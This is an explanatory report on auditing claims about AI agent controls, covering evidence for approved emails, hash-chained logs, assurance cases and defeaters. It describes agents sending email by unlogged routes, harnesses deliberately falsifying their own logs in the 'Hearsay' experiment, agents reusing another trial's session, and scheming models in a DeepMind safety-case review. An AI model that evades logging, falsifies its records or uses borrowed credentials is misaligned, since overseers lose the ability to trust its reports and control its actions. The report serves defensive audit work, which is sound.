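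The agent's log is also signed and hash-chained (each entry includes a hash of the previous one), and it passes verification. But the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the verdict on it is undecidable because the claim covers only emails the agent sent, and nobody can tell who sent this one.

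The undecidable verdicts show the example company what to change before it audits A1 over another month.

| Gap in the evidence | Change for A1 |
|---|---|
| No identifier links the records | The harness attaches one identifier to the approval, the tool call and the email |
| A log is lost | The identity service copies its approval log to a second store |
| The sender is unclear | Agents get their own mail account, and the mail server records which program sent each message |
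| The agent's team could have rebuilt the signed log | An outside party regularly receives the log's latest hash |

### Why one exception is enough

A single email settled the March claim, while any number of correct emails would have left it open until the auditor had accounted for all of them. Zhao and colleagues prove that this asymmetry is unavoidable under a model with four assumptions:

- The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may sign it. It may omit an action but never records one that it did not take.
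- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- An approval that an independent writer records for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

They call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. They show in a lemma that a sound rule must return "undecidable" when two possible histories of the same month leave identical records but the claim is true in only one of them. The rule depends only on the records, so it gives the same verdict for both histories, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

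Suppose an agent sends two emails with valid grants and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without a grant and doesn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who has only that log cannot tell whether the agent sent an email without a grant. A gateway's log would prove that the agent sent the third email, but the auditor would also need a complete grant log to show that no grant covered it.

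An exception such as the press email shows that the claim is false, whatever else happened in March. The gateway is accurate and the agent never invents an action, so the agent did send the email. The grant log is complete and contains no grant that covers the email, so none existed. A thousand matched emails are not enough to support the claim, because an auditor also has to rule out violations that nobody recorded.

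Zhao and colleagues' method has no track record yet. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs and signing the shortened log again. The test would count correct verdicts and wrongly reported contradictions, and measure how long each check takes.

### What support requires

Three conditions for support follow from the lemma, and each fails in a different way for A1.

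The auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, usually an independent record of every action. If the agent could always have taken one more violating action without changing any independent record, the records are always consistent with a history in which the claim is false, so no sound rule can return "supported". For A1, the mail server's log rules out an unrecorded violation only if every external email passes through that server. An agent that could reach an outside mail service from its sandbox could send email without going through the server. A1's evidence therefore depends partly on E1, which the company has not verified. The register's narrower claim, about emails sent through the connector, avoids this problem.

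The auditor should match the logs in both directions. Looking up each email from the mail server's log in the agent's log shows which emails are missing from the agent's log. Checking the agent's entries against the server's log shows which ones are for emails that the server never delivered. Financial auditors likewise distinguish completeness (the books record every event) from occurrence (the recorded events happened).

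An approval record has to show what the person approved. If the policy requires approval of the recipient and text, but the independent record shows only that someone approved message 4,117, the record would look the same if that person had approved a different recipient. This is the fault in A1. If the identity service stores only message numbers, every September delivery could match an approval even if the connector had sent some of them to the wrong people. The company has to store the approved recipient and a hash of the approved text. The draft standard on agent identity would not require this, because its minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

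Under P-7, one grant can list several documents for one recipient, so this condition does not require a separate click for each email. Zhao and colleagues prefer such batches because frequent prompts may make approvers less attentive.

A log's integrity and completeness need separate checks. A hash chain exposes a changed entry because the later hashes no longer match. The log's owner could rebuild the whole chain, but an earlier hash held by an outside party would reveal that. Neither measure detects an action that the agent never logged, since the omission changes no entry and no hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident recorder for agents and lists completeness as a non-goal. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that a valid signature does not show that the signed claims are true.

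All three conditions are necessary, but they do not guarantee support. For example, actions must also have no way to bypass the gateway.

### Harnesses that omit or invent entries

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the argument about hash chains in *Hearsay*. They gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

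The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. A proxy recorded every request to the model and every reply, and a separate monitor recorded each process the harness started and each file it changed. A script compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions and reported all 28 falsehoods.

That was an easy test, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before making 84 runs with another vendor's model, then altered copies of the logs. The script reported 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. On another set with five log formats, the script reported 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Further exemptions reduced the 37 to one, but the researchers wrote some of these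 exemptions after reading those logs.

The comparison also uncovered a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In the harder test, the logs of 19 of its 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this reason or one similar to it. L1 is the claim that the platform logs every tool call, so the company has to decide whether it covers rejected calls. An auditor investigating an attack would probably want those calls logged, because they can show what the attacker tried to do through an injected instruction.

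Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues asked three language models whether logs had been altered. One detected 49 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another detected 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, detected 37 per cent of the altered logs.

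An outside record can still be wrong if it is made in the wrong place. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed the output of any failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The proxy recorded the false result because the harness had sent that result to the model. The monitor had recorded the test's exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure), which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter. For A1, the corresponding place is the mail server, because if the connector wrongly told the agent that an email had gone to the approved recipient, a record of the agent's conversation would repeat the error.

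The experiment also shows that two assumptions in the model used by Zhao and colleagues can fail. They assume that the audited party never records an action it did not take, but a faulty harness can do so. Their verdict on the press email relies on this assumption, because only the agent's own log links the email to the agent rather than to a person using the same account. An auditor should look for a second link before reporting a violation, even though a firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself. The assumption about approvals can also fail. Some agents in the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues used another trial's session file, and an agent that used an approver's session could leave an approval that looks genuine.

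The runs in *Hearsay* lasted at most seven minutes and came from five harnesses under one operator, so the detection rates may not carry over to a large platform. The harness also must not be able to interfere with the ledger. In the 84 runs, it could not write to the ledger or connect to anything except through the proxy. To check that the operator had not altered the ledger either, *Hearsay* compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls and found no differences.

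### What existing agent software records

Few agent systems appear to provide tamper-evident or attested records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, and distinguishes traces that are merely logged from those that are tamper-evident or carry an attestation. The published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems it compares did not report tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. Without these protections, a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. The survey is a curated selection that grew from 15 starting works, and the systems may have features that their published descriptions omit.

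Dai and colleagues examined code instead of descriptions and reached a similar result. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept only an append-only log that the framework wrote, and the other 13 kept nothing of the kind. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the other partial credit. The example company should therefore expect to build its own independent records from the mail server, the identity service and the network.

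### The policy in force at the time

An auditor with complete records can still reach a wrong verdict by applying the wrong version of the policy. E1's claim depends on which hosts were on the approved list when each connection opened. Suppose an engineer removed a host from the list on 20 September. An auditor who used the later list would wrongly report a connection to that host on 12 September as a violation. If the engineer had instead added the host on 20 September, the auditor would miss a real violation.

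The code repository's history gives the time of each edit, but a gateway may load the edited list hours later. It is more reliable for the gateway to record, with each decision, a hash of the list it used.

Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards ProofWeave*, propose a general form of this record. When a control makes a decision, their software writes one signed entry that links the agent's purpose and attempted action, the control's decision, and the policy in force. An auditor can later reapply the attached policy to see whether it gives the same decision. The checks return pass, fail or indeterminate, and missing or interrupted evidence counts as indeterminate.

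Linking the three parts also helps explain a month with no visible incidents. A harmless final answer might mean that the agent never tried anything forbidden, that a control blocked the attempt, or that the attempt succeeded and left little trace. If the gateway records both attempts and decisions, the company can tell whether E1 refused 40 connections in September or none. A month without attempts may support the claim about September, but it gives no evidence that the gateway can refuse a connection.

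ProofWeave probably saves less work than its published figures suggest. In an example with 101 action records and 101 control records, Lupo and colleagues estimate that an auditor joining separate logs might have to consider 10,201 possible pairs, whereas ProofWeave leaves one. A shared identifier in two ordinary logs would remove most of that work. The figures are also calculated from assumed sizes rather than measured. The prototype covers only events that software submits to it, and its designers state that it does not prove that every event was reported. It therefore does not meet the coverage condition, although it solves the problem of policy versions.

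### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* will legally require high-risk AI systems in the European Union to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates for Article 12, which applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their designs change significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs don't change. The Commission can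 limit Article 12 for Annex I systems where product law protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Whether one of the example company's agents is high-risk depends on how a customer uses it or which product contains it.

Article 12 leaves the content of the logs largely open. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. aai-institute's *Record keeping* also notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 also does not mention an independent log writer or protection against tampering. A company could perhaps satisfy its wording with the harness's own log and still be unable to show that a person approved every email.

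*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* finds that logs usually record system events such as inputs, outputs and tool calls, but not the unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight that cause many serious failures. For A1, a record of what the approver saw on screen would help, though it would not show what they understood. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft by August 2026.

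### What a second record costs

The ledger built by Dai and colleagues requires a manageable amount of storage. Across the 84 runs and the later runs that completed the set of five log formats, it needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. It took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. The comparison software was small, with about 230 lines of standard parts plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format.

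Privacy is a more serious concern. A full record of model traffic would contain every document that the company's agents read for every customer. It would be a valuable target for attackers, and T1's tests would have to cover it as another store where customers' data might mix. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. For A1, these are the recipient, a hash of the text, the times of approval and delivery, the approver's account, the policy version and the linking identifier. Hashing the recipient's address as well would give limited protection, because someone could hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. A keyed hash, with its key stored elsewhere, makes that harder.

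Keeping too little can also prevent an auditor from checking a control. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), which proposes a format for sharing evidence between organisations, treats excessive disclosure as a privacy failure but warns that too little disclosure can leave the evidence insufficient. Its format requires whoever shares a record to list the omitted fields. If the company keeps only a hash of an email's text, an auditor can confirm that the approved and sent texts were identical but cannot check a rule about what the text may disclose.

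Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain. One way to allow deletion is to chain only the hashes and store the content separately in encrypted form, as *Agent Flight Recorder* does with its payloads. The company could then delete the content or its key when a customer leaves, and the chain would still verify.

Logs have to be kept long enough to check the claim they support. Article 19 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers a year, because the earliest records would be gone before the accountant could examine them.

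## Recording accepted and unverified controls in an assurance case

A control register describes one control at a time. A customer usually has a broader question, such as what would happen if hostile text misled an agent, and the answer depends on several controls working together. An assurance case sets out that answer as an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, a well-known kind of assurance case, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because the company's platform might be safe enough for sorting complaints about suppliers but not for handling medical records.

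An assurance case can acknowledge that some risks remain. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, starts from the premise that no system is free of risk. Its test is whether the remaining risks are tolerable, including those that come from not fully understanding the system. The company has a known risk, because nobody has built K1, and a risk from incomplete understanding, because it does not know whether L1 holds.

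### Claims, arguments and evidence

A case starts from a top claim, a statement about the whole system that is either true or false. The writer breaks this claim into narrower and narrower sub-claims until a test result or a set of records can support each of the lowest ones. At each step, the writer gives an argument for why the lower claims are enough to establish the one above. The writer also states the case's context, such as the system's version and permitted uses, and its assumptions, which are statements the case relies on without proof.

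The company could write a small case about misled agents, with one sub-claim called Reach and another called Trace.

| Claim | Statement | Current support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | A misled agent cannot widen its access, and the company can find out what it did | Reach and Trace |
| Reach | A misled agent gains no access beyond its current customer and task | T1 and K1 |
| Trace | The company can list every tool call the agent made | L1 and log retention |
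| T1 | Each customer's retrieval index stays apart | A passed test |
| K1 | The sandbox holds no long-lived credentials | None, because nobody has built it |
| L1 | The platform logs every tool call | A setting that turns logging on |
| Log retention | The company keeps its tool-call logs for a year | Records from the past year |

The context is the October 2026 release, used as the standard contract describes. One assumption is that the identity service identifies users correctly.

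Two notations are common for drawing assurance cases as trees. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is called a goal, the reasoning between goals a strategy, and an item of evidence a solution. GSN has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal that nobody has developed further. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only the three parts in its name, though users can add others. Using one notation consistently matters more than which one is used.

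CAE also offers five templates for the steps of an argument, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses three of them. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as the company did with the top claim. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess, such as "the company can list the agent's tool calls" in place of "the company can find out what the agent did". Evidence incorporation attaches a result to one of the lowest claims, as with the result of T1's test.

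Each step also needs a side-claim, which states why the step is valid. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer claims that it can take an AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. The whole process takes seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, so this condition is a side-claim. A reviewer can then ask whether managers would hesitate between activities.

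Reach also needs a side-claim, because T1 and K1 establish it only if the retrieval index and the sandbox's credentials are the only ways an agent could widen its access. That is doubtful, since an agent could also use a support engineer's credential for two customers. Writing down the side-claim exposes this problem, which neither control's register row shows.

### The OpenSSF requirement

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) awards passing, silver and gold badges to open-source projects. Its *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (All Levels)* requires a project seeking the silver badge to provide a security assurance case that "justifies why its security requirements are met". The case must have four parts, which the company could use as a template.

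| Required part | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| A description of the threat model | Hostile text in a document misleads an agent, or one customer tries to read another's documents |
| Clear trust boundaries | The edge of the sandbox, the tool gateway, and each connector on a supplier's server |
| An argument that the project has applied secure design principles | Agents receive only the permissions their task needs, and checks happen outside the model |
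| An argument that the project has countered common implementation weaknesses | The software follows a symbolic link before it checks the path |

A project could satisfy the criterion with an assurance case that lists neither accepted gaps nor untested controls. Another silver criterion comes closer, because it requires the project to document what security users can and cannot expect from the software. K1 belongs in that documentation as something users cannot yet expect.

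### Three meanings of "accepted"

People use the word "accepted" in assurance cases for three different things, and a case becomes misleading if it doesn't distinguish them.

A team may accept a claim because the evidence shows that it is true, as the company does with T1. Evidence about a real system is rarely conclusive, so the team judges whether it is strong enough and, if so, treats the claim as true in the rest of the argument.

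A team may also accept a claim as an assumption. For example, the company assumes that its identity service identifies users correctly and has not tested this for the assurance case. An assumption can be reasonable, but the case should label it as an assumption so that a reader can challenge it.

Finally, a manager may accept a gap, which means the company will operate for now even though a control is missing, failing or unproved. The company accepts K1's absence in this sense. The manager's signature doesn't make K1 true and is not evidence for it.

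A team that was already confident in a claim can easily confuse evidence with assumption. Barrett and colleagues describe two measures of how much an item of evidence E adds to a claim C. P(C) is the probability the team gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C|E) is the probability it gave afterwards.

Keynes(C, E) = log(P(C|E) / P(C))

Eells(C, E) = P(C|E) − P(C)

Suppose the team thinks L1 has an 80 per cent chance of being true. Reading the logging setting raises this to 82 per cent, while matching a month of tool calls against an independent record would raise it to 97 per cent. The Eells measure is 0.02 for the setting and 0.17 for the matched records. The Keynes measure, using natural logarithms, is about 0.02 for the setting and 0.19 for the matched records. If the company cited the setting and reported 82 per cent confidence in L1, nearly all of that confidence would come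 from what the team already believed, so L1 would in effect still be an assumption.

A second item of evidence adds the most support when it is likely if the claim is true, but the first item alone gave little reason to expect it. A dashboard that counts entries in the tool gateway's log adds almost no evidence beyond the log, because its count would match the log even if the log were missing some calls. An independent record of the calls could differ from the log, so a match between them is stronger evidence that the log is complete.

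A control can be both unverified and accepted, because "unverified" describes what the company knows and "accepted" describes what somebody has decided. If L1's test had to wait until spring, a manager could accept the uncertainty until then. K1 is different because the company knows the control does not exist.

### What an acceptance must record

A later reader can't tell from the entry "K1: risk accepted" whether the decision was sensible or still applies. A useful acceptance entry has seven fields. For example, K1's gap might be a key that the sandbox uses to install software.

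| Field | Entry for K1 |
|---|---|
| Gap | Every sandbox holds a key to the package mirror that is valid for a year |
| Harm it allows | A misled agent could read the company's private software packages or copy the key into its output |
| Compensating controls and their evidence | The mirror refuses the key from outside the company's network (test passed, 5 October 2026). The key cannot publish packages (test passed, 5 October 2026) |
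| Person with authority | The head of platform engineering, by name |
| Reason | The mirror cannot use short-lived credentials until its supplier's next release |
| Expiry date | 31 January 2027 |
| Events that reopen it | The key appears in an output or log, either compensating control fails, or the mirror begins to hold customers' data |

The description of harm has to be specific enough to compare with the compensating controls. The network restriction makes a stolen key nearly useless to an outsider, but it doesn't stop an agent inside the sandbox from reading private packages. The record should state clearly that the manager is accepting this remaining risk.

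Each compensating control needs its own evidence. The company leaves E1 out of K1's record until E1 passes a test. E1 is meant to limit the hosts to which an agent could send the key, but it is unverified, so listing it would address a known gap with a control that might not work.

The person who signs should have authority over what the company could lose and the means to pay for a repair. An engineer who maintains the sandbox might know the most about the key but has no authority to expose the company's private code. The manager can accept the gap internally, but if the company's website promises customers that sandboxes hold "no standing credentials", that promise is still false and the company has to correct it.

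The expiry date should follow from the reason for the acceptance. K1's acceptance lasts until January because the supplier expects to release the necessary feature by then. An arbitrary date a year away gives nobody cause to look at the problem sooner. The acceptance ends on its expiry date unless the manager makes a new decision with current evidence. The reopening events cover changes that could make the decision unsafe before then.

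### How K1 and L1 weaken the case

A defeater is a reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, and the doubts about L1 include all three.

| Type of defeater | What it challenges | Example for L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The mail server delivered an agent's email, but the log has no matching tool call |
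| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | The engineer read the logging setting in the staging environment |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The setting turns logging on, but this does not show that every call reaches the logger |

Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and challenging assurance cases. After investigating a defeater, which is a doubt about a claim, the team may refute it, so that it no longer counts, or sustain it, confirming that the doubt is justified. A sustained defeater leaves the claim unsupported, or false if the defeater is the exact opposite of the claim. If the investigation ends without an answer, the claim stays unsupported. An unsupported claim also leaves every claim above it unsupported, up to the top claim.

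The defeater for K1 is its negation, that the sandbox holds a long-lived credential. The company has confirmed that it does, so K1 is false. Reach depends on K1 and one other claim, so without K1 it is unsupported. It is also false, because a misled agent could use the credential to read private packages unrelated to its task.

The company could repair this part of the argument by narrowing K1 to "the only long-lived credential in the sandbox is the package mirror's read-only key" and narrowing Reach to cover only access to customers' data. The narrower K1 needs new evidence, such as a scan of every production sandbox for other keys. Some doubt would remain, because an engineer might have left a database password in one of the private packages, and a search of the packages might miss it.

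Assurance 2.0 calls a doubt that remains after such work a residual doubt. Somebody has to assess the risk it carries, based on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and then explicitly accept that risk. K1's acceptance therefore appears in the case twice, as an exception in the narrower claims and as a record of who accepted the remaining risk.

L1 can't be repaired in the same way, because the company doesn't know of any particular unlogged tool call that it could write into the claim as an exception. Whether some calls never reach the log is still unresolved, so L1, Trace and the top claim are unsupported. T1 and log retention keep their support because neither depends on L1.

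A manager could accept L1's uncertainty until the test, but Trace would still be unsupported. Assurance 2.0 allows a finished case to contain accepted residual doubts only if they are minor. Barrett and colleagues state that a case fails to establish its top claim if it contains a significant doubt that nobody can remove or reduce. Without L1, the company cannot support the claim that it can list an agent's tool calls, so the doubt is not minor. The manager would be deciding to run the platform without an adequate case for Trace, which may be defensible if the decision is openly recorded.

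Under this rule, one unresolved doubt can leave a top claim unsupported despite dozens of passed tests. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the tree shows which branch has the problem. Once the company has narrowed and supported Reach, it can offer that claim to customers separately while it tests L1.

The remaining doubts can extend beyond the company's own software. Barrett and colleagues list three categories of doubt from Assurance 2.0: doubts about whether the reasoning is fully deductive, about the evidence, and about steps that are logically valid but unsound in the setting where people use the system. They tentatively add a fourth category for outside conditions the developer doesn't control. For K1, that might include a flaw in the supplier's mirror software that lets an outsider bypass the network restriction.

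Monitoring is a common response to harms that nobody can predict, but a company that cannot foresee a new attack also has trouble estimating how likely its monitors are to miss it. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience in such cases. For Trace, this could mean being able to suspend an agent and restore a customer's data even if the tool-call log is incomplete.

### Attaching probabilities to the claims

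Some methods go further and calculate a probability for the top claim. Assurance 2.0 offers two simple formulas for a claim that depends on several components, which include both the sub-claims and the side-claims. If the components are independent, the product method multiplies their probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, as in the calculation for E1's six conditions:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the probabilities that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1:

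P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Barrett and colleagues assume independence for this formula too. But the formula holds as a lower bound without independence, because the chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances.

After the company narrows K1 and Reach, its small case has seven components: the four lowest claims and a side-claim for each of the three steps above them. Suppose the team gives L1 a probability of 70 per cent and each of the others 98 per cent. The product is 0.98⁶ × 0.7, or 62 per cent, and the sum of doubts gives at least 58 per cent. If a test raised L1 to 98 per cent, the results would be 87 and 86 per cent, so strong evidence for every component would still leave noticeable doubt about the top claim.

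Barrett and colleagues found the same difficulty in part of a cyber-misuse case that also had seven components. For the overall figure to reach 95 per cent, each component needed about 99.3 per cent under either formula. They doubt that developers could justify such high figures, especially for claims about the future, such as that executives would shut down a profitable system.

The calculation has other weaknesses. Adding a relevant claim that carries any doubt lowers the result, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Several components may also fail together, as E1's conditions can. Barrett and colleagues cite another study that interviewed 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little meaning to the absolute values.

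The company should therefore not tell a customer that it is 62 per cent confident, because under the rule on defeaters a probability for the top claim has no meaning while L1's doubt is unresolved. The figures can still help the team decide what to do first. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritising a defeater if it is likely to be sustained, has a large effect on the case and takes little effort to investigate. L1 has a large effect, and checking it requires only a second record and a script to compare that record with the log.

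They leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. If a thorough check finds no missing calls, the company has learned something about L1. But if an engineer discovers that the logging setting came from production after all, confidence should probably return to where it was.

### Defeater Cards

Teams often write doubts down too briefly for anyone else to use. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several defeaters in the published literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, drew 16 documentation criteria from them, and designed a card with a fixed set of fields. The company's card for L1 might look like this.

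| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | L1-D1; logging; evidence; version 1; 6 October 2026; open |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | L1; calls that the harness rejects may never reach the log; review of the harness code |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | The setting does not show which calls reach the logger; investigators will need rejected calls; high |
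| Who? | Automated tools, people's expertise | No automated tools; an engineer with experience of audit logs |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the system's life | A model sends several calls at once; frequency unknown; operation |
| Where? | Component, operating context | Harness and tool gateway; all production agents |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | Compare the log with an independent record; nobody has tried this yet; the record may miss unknown routes; calls may go unlogged until then |
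| Comments | Notes | The retrieval team disagrees that L1 covers rejected calls |

The status can be open, mitigated or residual. The fields for assumptions and triggers are particularly useful because a later engineer can use them to decide when to reconsider the doubt. Gohar and colleagues also want cards to preserve challenges and replies, including arguments the team rejected. They keep this material outside the diagram because including all of it would soon make the assurance case hard to read.

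A card does not replace an acceptance, because it has no field for an expiry date or for the person who accepts the risk. Its "Who?" section covers the people who found and reviewed the doubt. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording reviewers' professional backgrounds instead of their identities, to protect their privacy. That is reasonable for reviewers, but someone who accepts a risk has to be identifiable. The company can link the card for K1 to the signed acceptance.

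Completing every field on a card does not guarantee sound reasoning. An example card for a drone's collision-avoidance system lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaches of a two-second limit, without explaining how the two figures relate. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies and published twelve further examples, but left user studies to future work. The evidence so far shows that people can fill in the cards for quite different systems, but it does not show that the cards lead to safer decisions.

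### Residual risks in Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

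Google DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that the company had accepted these defeaters as residual risks. They found no explanation of why the risks were acceptable and no estimate of their size. In their view, nobody can accept a case's residual risks while the case still has unmitigated defeaters.

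If the example company's register had contained the same defeaters, the records would have lacked a description of the harm and a reason. "In the near future" is also a weak substitute for an expiry date. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. This is especially important for an argument based on inability, because developers are trying to make their models more capable.

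The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they applied the stricter standard suited to a deployment decision. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped to create Assurance 2.0, the method they used to assess the case. They had little contact with the company, which may have documents it did not publish. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses, and this openness allowed them to find the gap.

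### What OpenAI wants safety cases to cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

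OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and monitor training runs as they happen. They should also store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would help support a claim like Trace. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

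The guidelines also cover who may accept a risk. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and any incident response, and this should count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

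A veto for each reviewer makes it harder for one optimistic manager to accept a serious gap. Linking the decision to performance reviews gives managers a reason to care about its consequences, although it could also encourage them to describe incidents as minor. The automatic pause is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to stop a costly run. The example company could do something similar for K1 by having the mirror reject the old key after 31 January unless the manager has signed a new acceptance.

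OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. This is OpenAI's own account, and an outsider would need to see the safety cases to judge how well the company records the risks it accepts.

### Confirmation bias and paper confidence

A serious objection to assurance cases, associated with the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful results in its favour. They may produce a long, orderly document that increases everyone's confidence without making the system any safer. Leveson's alternative is to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

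Barrett and colleagues largely accept the diagnosis. They describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because developers want to reach a particular conclusion about their own product. For example, a developer might test for a dangerous ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. Acceptances are open to the same bias. A manager who wants to launch in November has an incentive to find K1's compensating controls convincing.

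Their response is to have challengers look for defeaters while the developers argue for safety. The team first challenges its own case, then colleagues from elsewhere in the organisation do, and finally outside reviewers do. The team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile-defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in that review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

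One success does not show how often outside reviews work. The review of Google DeepMind's case offers some further support, because its reviewers adopted Leveson's approach and found an undefined top claim and unexplained residual risks. It took six people about four person-months in total and produced only a first response, with no further exchange. A smaller company might not be able to do that for every release. The review also doesn't show whether it led Google DeepMind to a better decision.

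The comparison with a trial is also weak in another way. Opposing lawyers can correct each other's biases because a judge or jury decides between them. In a company, the manager who decides may also want the launch, and may choose the challengers and set their deadline. The two sides' biases will not cancel out if the developers have six months and full access while a challenger has two days and a summary.

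Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team makes its assurance case look stronger by omitting or misclassifying serious doubts, or by adding trivial ones that it can easily refute. A case with 40 refuted defeaters may look more rigorous than one with three open ones, but the count is little evidence that anyone looked for the serious problems.

Leveson's objection is strongest against cases that contain only supporting evidence. Abandoning the written argument would not remove the bias, because managers would still decide to launch, and it would leave outsiders with less to examine. For K1, the company gives an engineer from another team access to the sandbox and a week to argue against the acceptance before the manager signs. The engineer first objects that the draft lists E1 as a compensating control although nobody has tested it. The manager removes E1 from the record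 and brings the expiry date forward from June to January.

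## Keeping the links true after changes and showing them to outsiders

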